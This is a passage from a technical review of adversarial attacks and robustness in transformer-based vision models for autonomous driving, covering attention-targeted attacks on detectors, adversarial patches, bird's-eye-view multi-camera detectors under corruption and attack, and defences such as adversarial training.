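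DINO-Swin-L is a detector that descends from Deformable DETR and has a Swin backbone. It shares only its name with the DINO series of pretrained models.

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their 1.44 on this detector with 7.3 for AFOG, which they treat as the best earlier attack. However, the version of AFOG that makes objects disappear had already reached 2.4, and it did more damage than dispersion on all six DINO detectors that both teams tested. On DETR-R50, the new attack is clearly stronger, at 0.97 against 4.1.

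The attack was more effective because it targeted the attention logits rather than the weights that the softmax computes from them. It reduced DETR-R50 to 0.97 mAP, while a dispersion attack on the weights left it at 7.96. When the softmax gives one token nearly all the weight, small changes in the logits barely change the weights, so the gradient is too small to guide PGD well.

Deformable attention is also vulnerable, even though each query reads only a few positions, because the weights for those positions come from the query's own features, which an attacker can alter through the pixels. The same four corruptions therefore work on the few sampled positions as they do on the whole image. Dispersion did less harm to the deformable detector, leaving it with 4.18 mAP compared with 0.97 for DETR, both with a ResNet-50 backbone, but the difference has no practical value at such low accuracy.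 The sampled positions probably lie mostly on or near the object, so even an equal average of them preserves some relevant information.

### Is attention the weak point?

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, because four different corruptions all defeated the detectors. Their experiments cannot quite establish this, because a perturbation reaches the encoder only through the backbone, so it changes the image features that attention combines as well as the attention weights. Random noise is too weak a comparison, since any optimised perturbation would do more harm. A better test would process the attacked image with the attention weights from the clean one. If the model then detected the objects again, the altered attention weights would be the cause of the failure.

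The perturbations also transferred between detectors. Those computed on DETR-R50 reduced a DINO detector from 49.2 to 12.2 mAP, and those computed on DINO reduced DETR from 42.1 to 12.4. The two detectors use different kinds of attention, but both have a ResNet-50 backbone, which may account for part of the transfer.

Undefended CNN detectors without self-attention can also fail almost completely. Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG with the same budget on three such detectors, using VOC, an older photo dataset with 20 classes. Faster R-CNN fell from 67.4 to 2.4 mAP, YOLOv3 from 83.4 to 2.3 and SSD from 76.1 to 0.5. The models are old, and their scores are not directly comparable with those on COCO.

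Jayasundara and colleagues also point to a mathematical property of attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention, the ordinary kind, is not Lipschitz. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, limits how much the function can magnify a change in its input. A convolution has such a limit because its weights are fixed. Attention multiplies tokens by one another, so the magnification can grow as the token values get larger.

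Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, c and −c. Let the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The output for the first token is 0. If that token rises from 0 to 0.01, its output rises by about 0.01 when c = 1, by 0.67 when c = 10 and by 57.5 when c = 100. A large enough c makes the ratio of output change to input change exceed any chosen bound L.

Attention therefore comes with no general guarantee that small changes have small effects, but this explains less about the attacks. Pixel values have a limited range, so the tokens in a trained detector do too, and within that range some finite L exists, although it may be enormous. A typical CNN has a finite L for all inputs, yet PGD defeats it because each layer can magnify a change and the factors multiply. The proof also concerns dot-product attention, whereas DINO, which collapsed under attack too, uses deformable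 attention in its encoder. Jayasundara and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation and note that it describes a worst case.

### How one patch can draw every query

Adversarial patches are better evidence of a weakness specific to attention. The attention weights of a query add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose an attacker controlled a fourth patch in the pedestrian example and gave it a logit of 8. It would take 99.6% of the weight. If its value were 0, the evidence for a person would fall from 0.70 to 0.003, wherever the patch was in the image. In a CNN, a small patch in the corner can affect distant positions only through many layers of fixed filters.

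Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that a single patch can draw the attention of nearly all queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries often lie close together, as do the keys, with a gap between the two groups. If one key moves across the gap, it becomes the best match for most of the queries. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore alters the patch to raise the average attention logit between the queries and the patch's key.

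Standard attacks tend to miss this weakness. In the ViTs that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so PGD mostly changes what the patch contributes and hardly changes how much attention it receives. Tests that relied on standard attacks could therefore overestimate how well transformers resist patches.

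For image classification, Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, covering 0.5% of the image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0%, and ViT-B's from 85.0% to 0.1%. An improved version of standard PGD reduced ViT-B to 3.1%, so the special loss was not essential here. DeiT-B, which has nearly the same design as ViT-B but different training, kept 13.1%. The corner position also favours the CNN, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could harm it more.

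The attacks on DETR used a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in one corner, less than 0.64% of the image. With a ResNet-101 backbone, DETR scored 54.4 mAP on clean images, 31.8 under a standard patch attack and 2.1 under Attention-Fool. The scores excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch made DETR miss objects elsewhere in the image. It did this by redirecting attention, and a loss that targeted only attention in the first encoder layer, with no term for the detector's output, was just as effective.

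The effect was much weaker with a ResNet-50 backbone, where DETR fell from 53.0 points to 21.0. The test covered only 100 COCO images, and the attackers had the model's weights and computed a new patch for each image.

### When patches hurt ViTs less

*Patch-Fool* (2022) used a similar attack and also found ViTs more vulnerable than CNNs, but the ranking depended on how many pixels the attack changed within each patch and how strongly. This helps reconcile the patch results with the early claim about ViTs. A strong change in one patch gives attention a specific place to fail, unlike a faint change spread over the whole image.

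In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found that ViTs were more robust than CNNs when natural corruption affected some patches, but more vulnerable when an attacker had computed the patches' content. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) attributes both results to attention, which can largely ignore a patch that contains only noise but is easy to steer towards a patch designed to attract it. Mud on a lens might therefore affect a ViT less than a CNN, but that would not show that the ViT can resist an attacker.

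The attack on ViTs required the adversarial patch to line up with the grid the model uses to divide the image. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), Gu and colleagues found that a shift of one pixel could sharply reduce the attack's success. In images from a moving car, a fixed object shifts by many pixels between frames, so such a patch would seldom stay aligned. DETR uses overlapping CNN features instead of separate patches, so misalignment may not protect it.

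Deformable attention, used in newer detectors, makes attacks harder because each query reads only a few positions of its own, so no single key can attract all the queries. Patches on the objects themselves remain a threat, at least to detectors with ordinary attention. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) uses such a patch to disrupt both the encoder's self-attention and the decoder's cross-attention, which earlier patch attacks had overlooked. Jayasundara and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Alam and colleagues that uses two patches against deformable attention. One patch redirects nearby tokens to sample the image at the other, which contains the harmful pattern. The attacker therefore has to control two regions of the image instead of one.

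## What changes when attention combines several cameras?

The networks discussed so far mostly process one image at a time, but a car with six cameras needs a single description of its surroundings, in metres. The older method runs a detector on each image and merges the boxes afterwards. If one camera captures the cab of a passing lorry and the next captures its trailer, the merging step has to match two partial boxes to one vehicle. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) model combines the features from all the images on a top-down map, then detects objects there.

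The main difficulty is again distance, which a camera image does not record. The survey *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception* (2022) puts recovering this information first among the field's core problems. It also lists adapting to different sensor arrangements, which vary between car models.

### BEVFormer, from the map back to the images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, start with an empty map and work backwards to the cameras. The map is a grid of 200 by 200 cells centred on the car. Each cell is 0.512 metres wide, so the map extends 51.2 metres in every direction, and each cell has its own learned query. For every new set of six images, the model goes through these steps:

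1. A backbone turns the images into features at 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the original resolution.
2. Each query reads the previous map. The model first shifts that map to allow for the car's own movement, so that a cell stands for the same piece of ground in both. Other vehicles have moved too, so the query samples a few learned positions around its cell instead of the cell alone.
3. The model converts the cell's place in the grid into metres and sets up four points above one another, at heights from −5 to 3 metres.
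4. It projects these points into the cameras. Most cells appear in only one or two images.
5. Deformable attention samples four positions around each projected point in each head, and the model averages the results over the cameras that see the cell.

A small network then processes each cell, and steps 2 to 5 repeat in six layers. The finished map goes to the detection and segmentation heads, and the model keeps it for the next frame.

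The projection is ordinary camera geometry. For the cell in column x and row y, the position in metres is

x′ = (x − 100) × 0.512, y′ = (y − 100) × 0.512,

so the cell at (120, 150) lies 10.2 metres from the car along one axis and 25.6 metres along the other. A point at height h above that cell appears at pixel (u, v), where

d · [u, v, 1]ᵀ = T · [x′, y′, h, 1]ᵀ.

T is the camera's known projection matrix, and dividing by the scale factor d makes the last entry on the left equal 1.

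Geometry therefore determines roughly where each query samples the images, and attention only adjusts those locations, so the model depends on accurate calibration. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, a point 50 metres away shifts sideways by nearly 90 centimetres, or almost two cells, although the learned offsets might absorb part of the error. The network also has to learn to resolve distance during training, because cells along the same line of sight project to nearly the same pixels and a car's features could belong to any of them.

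Li and colleagues also tested global attention, in which every query attends to all the features from every camera. With 40,000 queries and about 33,600 tokens from the six images, this would require 1.3 billion scores per head and layer. To fit it into memory, they reduced the grid to 100 by 100 cells and used only one feature resolution. Without the previous map, this version scored 40.4 NDS on nuScenes, compared with 42.3 for a version that read only the projected points and 44.8 for deformable attention. The reductions explain some of the deficit, since in the full model the smaller grid lowered the score by 1.3 points and the single resolution by 0.6. Still, the result gives no sign that attending to every feature helps when geometry can be used to select the relevant ones.

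The previous map helped much more, raising NDS from 44.8 to 51.7. About 4.1 of those 6.9 points came from better speed estimates, with the average error falling from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second. A single set of images gives little information about speed. The previous map also raised recall by more than six percentage points on objects that were at most 40% visible, such as a cyclist who has just gone behind a van.

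The full BEVFormer model took about 540 milliseconds to process each set of images on a V100, a data-centre processor. The backbone took 391 milliseconds and the six BEVFormer layers took 130. Using one layer instead of six cut the 130 milliseconds to 25 and lowered NDS by 1.6 points.

### Object queries and estimated depth

A model can also skip the map and use queries that each stand for a possible object, as DETR does. In *DETR3D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), each query predicts a point in space as the centre of its object. The model projects the point into all six camera images, samples the features there, averages them over the cameras that see the point and adds the result to the query. The queries then exchange information through self-attention. After six such layers, each query outputs either a 3D box or "no object". Wang and colleagues report the clearest advantage over single-camera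 detectors where the views of two cameras overlap.

However, if DETR3D predicts the wrong centre, it may sample the road beside the target car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PETR*, criticise it for this and for reading only single points. Their model lets every object query attend to the features of all six images. It marks 64 possible distances along each feature's line of sight, converts them into positions around the car carrying the cameras, and adds an encoding of these positions to the feature. Features of the same area from neighbouring cameras therefore get similar encodings, and a query can find them without any projection.

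The other main approach estimates depth explicitly. In *BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the network predicts how far away each part of an image is, moves the image features to those distances, and collects them on a map, which convolutions then process. A depth error puts features in the wrong place, so a 10% error at 40 metres shifts a car by four metres, about its own length. *BEVDepth* (2022) found existing detectors' depth estimates unreliable and trained the depth prediction directly, using lidar measurements as the correct answers and accounting for each camera's properties.

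The original nuScenes results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | How it gets from images to 3D | NDS, validation | NDS, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Object queries read projected points | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| PETR | Object queries attend to all six images | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| BEVDet (Base) | Estimated depth, then a map | 47.2 | – |
| BEVFormer, no previous map | Map queries read around projected points | 44.8 | 49.5 |
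| BEVFormer | The same, plus the previous map | 51.7 | 56.9 |

On the validation images, PETR, which attends to all six camera images, scored only 0.8 points higher than DETR3D, which samples them at single locations. By 2023, two newer camera models, SOLOFusion and Sparse4D, had reached 53.8 and 54.4 on the same images. BEVFusion, which adds lidar, scored 71.4. The models differ in backbone, image size and pretraining, so the small gaps mean little.

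### Noise, blur and darkness

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors of similar size on nuScenes to see whether an explicit map makes a detector more robust. The baseline was FCOS3D, a CNN that processes each camera separately. TransFusion and BEVFusion also use lidar, which the image corruptions do not affect. The table shows mAP.

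| Model | Transformer | Map | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | No | 29.8 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| BEVDet | No | Yes | 29.2 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| BEVDepth | No | Yes | 33.2 | 4.7 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| DETR3D | Yes | No | 34.7 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | Yes | 37.0 | 16.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| TransFusion | Yes | No | 67.2 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 39.8 |
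| BEVFusion | Yes | Yes | 68.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 43.9 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that both transformers and maps make camera models more robust to natural corruptions. For noise, the evidence supports only the claim about transformers. BEVFormer, which uses a map, and DETR3D, which doesn't, both kept about 45% of their clean mAP, while the three CNNs kept 9 to 14%. For motion blur, the map seems to help. BEVFormer kept 65% and DETR3D 54%, and the two CNNs with maps did far better than FCOS3D. But BEVFormer also has a memory of earlier frames, which DETR3D lacks, so the map may not explain the whole difference between them.

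BEVFormer scored 20.1 at night, compared with 37.2 by day. Rain hardly changed any model's score, and BEVFormer scored slightly higher in rain (38.3) than in sunshine (36.6). This may be because nuScenes includes rainy scenes for training, unlike the clear-weather datasets used to train most models tested on ACDC. Training on night scenes also helps. FCOS3D scored 22.6 NDS at night in this study, but a version trained only on daytime scenes scored 8.5, according to Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*.

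That study extends *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that applies eight artificial corruptions to the nuScenes validation images, each at three strengths. The original covered 26 camera models, and the extension covers 33 models, including three with lidar. RoboBEV's resilience rate is the share of its clean NDS that a model keeps on corrupted images, averaged over corruptions and strengths. Multiplying this rate by the clean NDS gives the model's average NDS on corrupted images.

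| Model | NDS, clean | NDS, corrupted | Share kept | In darkness | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 71% | 66% | 45% |
| PETR (VoVNet backbone) | 45.5 | 29.6 | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 31.3 | 60% | 49% | 36% |
| BEVDepth | 40.6 | 23.1 | 57% | 43% | 21% |
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | 37.7 | 19.5 | 52% | 29% | 17% |
| BEVDet (Swin backbone) | 40.4 | 18.7 | 46% | 12% | 17% |
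| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 | 65% | 49% | 26% |

Models that do not estimate depth generally kept more of their score under corruption. Depth errors may explain this, since snow and darkness caused both the largest depth errors and the worst detection losses in BEVDepth. But the groups also differ in other ways. The depth-based models mostly received images of 704 by 256 pixels, while DETR3D and BEVFormer received the full 1600 by 900. Most of the depth-free models had also started from a pretrained 3D detector. Similar pretraining raised BEVDet's resilience rate from 53% to 56%, but a PETR model without it kept 61%, so pretraining does not explain the whole difference.

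BEVDet lost more of its score in the dark with a Swin backbone than with a ResNet-50, keeping 12% instead of 29%. This differs from most comparisons of image models in bad weather, which favoured transformer backbones.

### When cameras fail

A map that combines overlapping views might compensate for a broken camera. Zhu and colleagues blacked out three non-adjacent cameras out of six and scored only objects in the areas where two cameras' views normally overlap, so that one working camera could still see each object. FCOS3D's score dropped by almost nothing because it doesn't combine the views. The scores of the models that do combine them dropped more, but BEVFormer still scored higher than DETR3D.

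Most of a camera's view has no such overlap. When RoboBEV removes two, four or five cameras, BEVFormer keeps 61% of its NDS on average. This figure can overstate how much the car still detects, because half of NDS covers only matched boxes. A car that detects every vehicle in front and none behind can still score well on that half.

When Xie, Kong and colleagues added the benchmark's corruptions to BEVFormer's training images, its score in artificial snow doubled from 18.6 to 38.1, but its score with missing cameras rose only from 31.5 to 32.7. Unlike a snowy image, a black one contains no information the network can learn to use. M-BEV, a pretraining method in which the network reconstructs hidden views, helped more, raising a PETR model's score from 23.5 to 27.6. Earlier frames can also supply some of the missing information. SOLOFusion, which combines recent frames with a longer history,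 kept 71% of its score with missing cameras, the best result in the benchmark, while versions with only the recent frames or only the long history kept 65%.

### Two studies of attacks that seem to disagree

Zhu and colleagues found that maps made detectors easier to attack. BEVFormer had the highest clean score of the camera models, 37.0 mAP, but a ten-step projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced it to 6.3, one of the lowest scores. The other models with maps also did worse under attack than their counterparts without them.

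To find the reason, they compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, which has the same ResNet-101 backbone. The attack changed the backbone's features by almost the same amount in both models (a normalised error of 4.80 and 4.75), so they looked for the difference in the later stages. In BEVFormer's map, the attack produced strong responses in empty cells, which the detection head turned into nonexistent objects. DETR3D has no such grid. This explanation is reasonable, but the similar errors do not prove it, because feature changes of the same size can differ in how much harm they do. BEVFormer also differs from DETR3D in its memory, which could contribute to the result.

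Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, report more favourable results for BEV models. They separated attacks on an object's class from attacks on its position, orientation and speed. BEV models had no clear advantage under attacks on the class. Under pixel attacks on position, BEVDepth scored 16.9 NDS, compared with 11.1 for the best single-camera detector. They found that detectors without a depth estimate could be more robust, and DETR3D was the best example.

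The studies disagree partly because they classify DETR3D differently. Zhu and colleagues count it as a model without BEV because it never builds a map, while Xie, Li and colleagues count it as BEV because it combines several cameras in 3D space. DETR3D's robustness is therefore evidence against BEV in the first study and for it in the second. When both studies compare the same two models, their results largely agree. Averaged over the white-box attacks that Xie, Li and colleagues ran, DETR3D scored 17.6 NDS, BEVFormer without its memory 15.9, and BEVFormer with it 14.5.

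Labels do not fully explain the difference between the two studies, since both classify BEVDet and BEVDepth as BEV detectors and FCOS3D as a non-BEV detector. For these models, the target of the attack matters. Zhu and colleagues attacked the detectors' whole training objective, which includes the classes. Xie, Li and colleagues found that attacks on the class alone left BEVDepth at 14.4 NDS and FCOS3D at 15.4, so the BEV advantage they found was limited to attacks on position. The attack strengths also differ, because Xie, Li and colleagues averaged over runs of 1 to 50 small steps, and the short runs could not use the full perturbation budget. They tested the attacks only on nuScenes-mini, a small subset of nuScenes, so gaps of a point or two are uncertain.

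The claim about depth-free models needs a similar qualification. PETR does not estimate depth either, but its ResNet-50 version scored 11.9 under attack, while BEVDepth with the same backbone scored 14.9. Patches meant to change the predicted class reduced PETR's score to 8.9 and DETR3D's to 18.0. PETR is the only model here in which every query can attend to every part of every image, and in ordinary attention a single patch can attract all the queries. This may be why the patches hurt PETR more than DETR3D, where each query samples only a few points, but the two models also differ in backbone and image size.

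The attacks hurt every detector, and all averaged below 20 NDS except a version of BEVDepth that also used a clean earlier frame. A patch trained on one model can also work against another. Xie, Li and colleagues trained one patch per attack on FCOS3D and pasted it onto objects in new scenes, where it cut PETR's accuracy by over 70% compared with a random patch of the same size.

### Patches that stay on the object

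A patch on a real car has to be geometrically consistent between two cameras that see it at once and from one frame to the next. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by fixing the patch's size and position in 3D space and projecting it into every image, so its shape changed with the viewpoint. They compared patches recomputed for each object in each frame with patches that stayed the same throughout a scene. The table gives NDS for patches at their 10% size setting.

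| Model | Clean | New patch in each frame | Same patch through the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 37.7 | 11.8 | 15.3 |
| BEVDet | 37.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| BEVDepth | 40.4 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| BEVFormer | 47.9 | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| TransFusion | 70.9 | 60.1 | 66.4 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 49.5 | 60.7 |

The patches in the middle column were added flat to the images, without 3D projection. When patches were projected onto objects seen by two cameras and recomputed for each frame, BEVFormer still did slightly worse than DETR3D (9.6 against 10.3), so being visible to two cameras did not protect an object.

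BEVFormer did best among the camera models when the patch had to stay the same across frames. Zhu and colleagues credit its memory, because the attacker has to find one pattern that works on many frames and on the maps carried over between them. A fixed patch is the more realistic threat, since an attacker can't repaint a vehicle for every frame. But BEVFormer still lost 39% of its score, and the researchers added the patches digitally, so the test leaves out printing, lighting and dirt. Some of the loss may come from the patch covering part of the object, since the comparison is with clean images.

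### How memory dilutes or accumulates an error

A simplified calculation shows why memory can both help and harm. Suppose each new map takes 60% of its content from the current images and 40% from the previous map, and that an attack causes an error of 1 in whatever comes from the images. After a run of clean frames, the error at frame t is

eₜ = 0.6 · aₜ + 0.4 · eₜ₋₁,

where aₜ is 1 for an attacked frame and 0 for a clean one. One attacked frame causes an error of 0.6, which then falls to 0.24 and 0.10. If the attack continues, the error grows from 0.6 to 0.84 and 0.94 and approaches 1. The memory weakens a brief attack but leaves traces of it for a few frames, and it gives no lasting protection against a persistent one. A real model chooses its weights by attention and can amplify errors, so it may do worse than this.

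Xie, Li and colleagues measured the error in BEVFormer's map directly. When they attacked only the eleventh frame, the error was 0.16. When they attacked every frame, it rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28.

The effect of earlier frames on detection under attack depended on the model. With a clean earlier frame, BEVDepth's score under attack rose from 14.9 to 21.4 NDS, and BEVDet's rose from 10.7 to 15.9. Both models also scored higher without an attack when they had the extra frame, which accounts for some of the gain. When every frame was attacked, the larger BEVFormer scored lower with memory (14.5) than without it (15.9). Xie, Li and colleagues present this as evidence that errors accumulate, but their smaller BEVFormer still scored higher with memory (15.9) than without it (13.2). Accumulated errors can therefore cancel the benefit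 of memory, but do not always do so.

Bad weather such as fog resembles a persistent attack because it affects every frame. In RoboBEV, BEVFormer kept 60% of its score on corrupted images with memory and 69% without, but its average score on those images was still higher with memory (31.3 against 28.6). Xie, Kong and colleagues also found that the error in the map of the version with memory grew over successive corrupted frames, but stayed below that of a model without memory.

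### Adding lidar

Lidar protects a detector from most camera problems. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian noise in the images reduced BEVFusion from 68.5 to 63.4 mAP and TransFusion from 67.2 to 65.9. A one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 10.0 points and BEVFormer's by 30.6.

Image attacks degraded BEVFusion more than TransFusion because BEVFusion merges camera and lidar features on its bird's-eye-view map before it proposes any objects, while TransFusion makes its first proposals from lidar alone. BEVFusion was more robust when the attacker altered only the lidar points, so relying on lidar for the first proposals moves some of the risk from the camera to the lidar. When the attacker altered both inputs, BEVFusion tended to be less robust than TransFusion.

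Fusion models can depend on lidar so heavily that the cameras cannot replace it. Xie, Kong and colleagues blacked out every camera, and BEVFusion's mAP fell only from 68.5 to 62.5. They then kept the cameras and removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car. BEVFusion's mAP fell to 7.9, although the same design trained on cameras alone scored 35.6. With no lidar at all, none of the fusion models worked. The cameras still supplied the necessary images, but the network had never been trained to work from them alone. Developers who want either sensor to cover for the other therefore have to train and test the model for the loss of each.

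Bad images can also make a fusion model worse than lidar alone. In artificial darkness, BEVFusion scored 67.9 NDS, compared with 69.3 for a version trained only on lidar. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, real night scenes lowered its score much further, from 71.5 to 46.7. Lidar supplies its own light, and BEVFusion still scored 68.0 with its cameras blacked out, so the night scenes must be harder for other reasons as well, such as which objects appear in them. The camera models' losses at night therefore also overstate the effect of darkness itself. RoboBEV left fog and snow out of its fusion tests because they affect lidar too, which leaves a gap in the evidence. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of single-vehicle and shared perception, still lists sensor degradation among the open problems.

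### Predicting the map before reading the images

If memory helps but lets bad images into the map, a model could first predict the map from the past and then take only what fits from the current images. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, add such a step to existing BEV models:

1. A small transformer takes the last repaired map and the car's own movement and predicts the current map.
2. The predicted map supplies the queries for cross-attention, and the possibly corrupted current map supplies the keys and values.
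3. A learned gate α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the result to add:

repaired map = predicted map + α · CrossAttn(predicted map, current map).

RESBev, which can be added to models such as BEVFormer, was trained on two attacks and three natural corruptions and tested on five others, including snow, darkness and missing cameras. On these five, it raised BEVFormer's average NDS from 27.9 to 50.8, almost matching the 51.8 BEVFormer scores on clean images. BEVDiffuser, a 2025 method that uses a diffusion model to learn to remove noise from the map, reached 43.4. RESBev slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second. When RESBev was added to the older map model Lift-Splat-Shoot, accuracy fell by at most about 2% over 50 consecutive corrupted frames, so errors hardly accumulated.

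There are reasons to doubt the size of these gains. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, the repaired model scored 28.4 IoU on vehicles with one camera missing and 28.3 with four missing, though one would expect a larger loss when most of the view is gone. A prediction based on earlier frames can preserve cars the model has already seen, but, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot include one that has just driven up on the blind side.

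The unrepaired models also did surprisingly badly. BEVFusion scored 52.2 NDS on overly bright images, although it had scored 70.2 under the corresponding corruption in RoboBEV and 68.0 with no working cameras. The corruption settings differ, and the BEVFusion versions may too, but such a low baseline makes any repair look more effective.

Zhuo and colleagues tested RESBev against attacks, but they do not report one designed to defeat the prediction and the gate as well as the original detector. An attacker who knew about both could look for a change that fits the predicted map closely enough to pass through cross-attention. Because each repaired map feeds the next prediction, even a small error might persist.

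Newer attacks also go beyond small changes to pixels. Zhuo and colleagues describe a 2025 test that swaps objects in the scene, and an earlier attack, *Fool the Hydra*, that exploits the way a detector matches features between cameras. RESBev was not among the defences tested against those attacks, and its own tests did not include them.

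## Which defences help, and are larger vision-language models safer?

A defence can look strong only because nobody has attacked it properly. An attacker who knows about a defence, such as the map repair in RESBev, can account for it when computing the perturbation. Such adaptive attacks have broken many defences that had good published results. Defences also have drawbacks, which may include lower accuracy on ordinary images, longer training, or milliseconds of extra processing time in the car.

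### Training on attacked images

The most common defence, adversarial training, makes the attack part of the training. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, x and y for a training image and its label, δ for the perturbation, ε for the budget, J for the loss, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which training solves approximately with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. At every update the model faces perturbations computed against its current weights, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. The finished model also runs as fast as any other.

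Vision transformers respond to adversarial training at least as well as CNNs. The toolkit paper *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ViT-S beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 1.3 points on clean ImageNet images and by 4.3 points under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The ViT-S also beat an earlier robust model of the same size by 3.7 points under attack, so the training recipe matters almost as much as the architecture. Recipes are still improving. *S2O* (2026) uses statistics of the model's weights during adversarial training, which added 2.2 points of robust accuracy for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S on a small subset of ImageNet.

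Adversarial training helps less when the attack differs from the one used in training. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested traffic-sign classifiers on signs with specially shaped shadows, which the training had not included. Adversarial training raised a small ViT's accuracy on these signs from 23% to 60%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary signs from 96% to 68%. A YOLOv5 classifier's accuracy rose by 13 points on the shadowed signs and fell by 21 points on ordinary ones. Few carmakers would accept a classifier that misreads about three in ten ordinary signs to resist an attack that most cars will never encounter.

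### Robust segmentation depends on the test

An attack on a segmentation model has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain that the usual loss does this badly because the more wrong a pixel's prediction already is, the more it influences the perturbation. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that are already misclassified. The paper's own attack runs 300 steps with each of three new losses, which reduce or remove this influence or give rare classes more weight, and keeps the worst result for the model. It reduced the mIoU of DDC-AT, an earlier defence with good published results, to 0.1 at a budget of 2/255.

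Their own models start from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. On the VOC photographs, 50 epochs of training with a two-step attack gave 60.8 mIoU at an attack budget of 4/255. With an ordinary backbone, the same 50 epochs gave 0.1 mIoU, and it took 300 epochs to reach 59.6. The table shows their results on ADE20K, the general collection of labelled scenes, with a five-step attack in training.

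| Model | Clean mIoU | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter with ViT-S | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T (CNN) | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

The transformer has no clear advantage over the CNN. It scores slightly lower at the smallest perturbation budget and slightly higher at the others. Both models lose about half their score at 4/255, the budget used in training, and nearly all of it at three times that budget. A ConvNeXt model that training failed to make robust scored 36.4 on clean images, so robustness lowered the CNN's clean score by about five points.

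For road scenes, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retested well-known defences with ten attacks, keeping the most damaging one for each image. These are their results for PSPNet, a CNN, on Cityscapes at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean mIoU | mIoU under the ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.3 | 0.0 |
| Half attacked images (DDC-AT) | 63.9 | 0.0 |
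| Half attacked images (SegPGD) | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| All attacked images (PGD) | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| All attacked images (SegPGD) | 31.2 | 20.3 |

Mixing clean and attacked images preserved most of the clean accuracy but gave no protection. Training only on attacked images gave some protection but halved the clean score. In a car, this second model would perform worse on every trip than the ordinary model that Sakaridis and colleagues tested in fog, darkness, rain and snow, which scored 38.0.

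*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Its attack starts with the least certain pixels and then spreads to the more certain ones. Training on such images lowered a DeepLabv3 CNN's mIoU from 60.1 to 50.9 on clean Cityscapes images but raised it from 1.5 to 25.4 under 20 steps of PGD. However, the training objective also combines clean and attacked images, the kind of mixture that failed completely in the stricter test. The score was also still falling quickly, from 33.1 at 10 steps to 25.4 at 20. Halmosi and colleagues used attacks of 200 steps or more, so the real figure is probably well below 25.

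Averages can also hide which objects the training protects. On VOC, Halmosi and colleagues found that the ten attacks reduced the ordinary mIoU of one of Croce and colleagues' models from 72.1 to 32.8. When they scored each image separately and ignored the background, the score fell from 42.3 to 7.3. The model still segmented large objects but missed small ones, which in traffic include pedestrians who are still far enough away to avoid. The Cityscapes models did not show this pattern, so it may depend on the dataset or the training.

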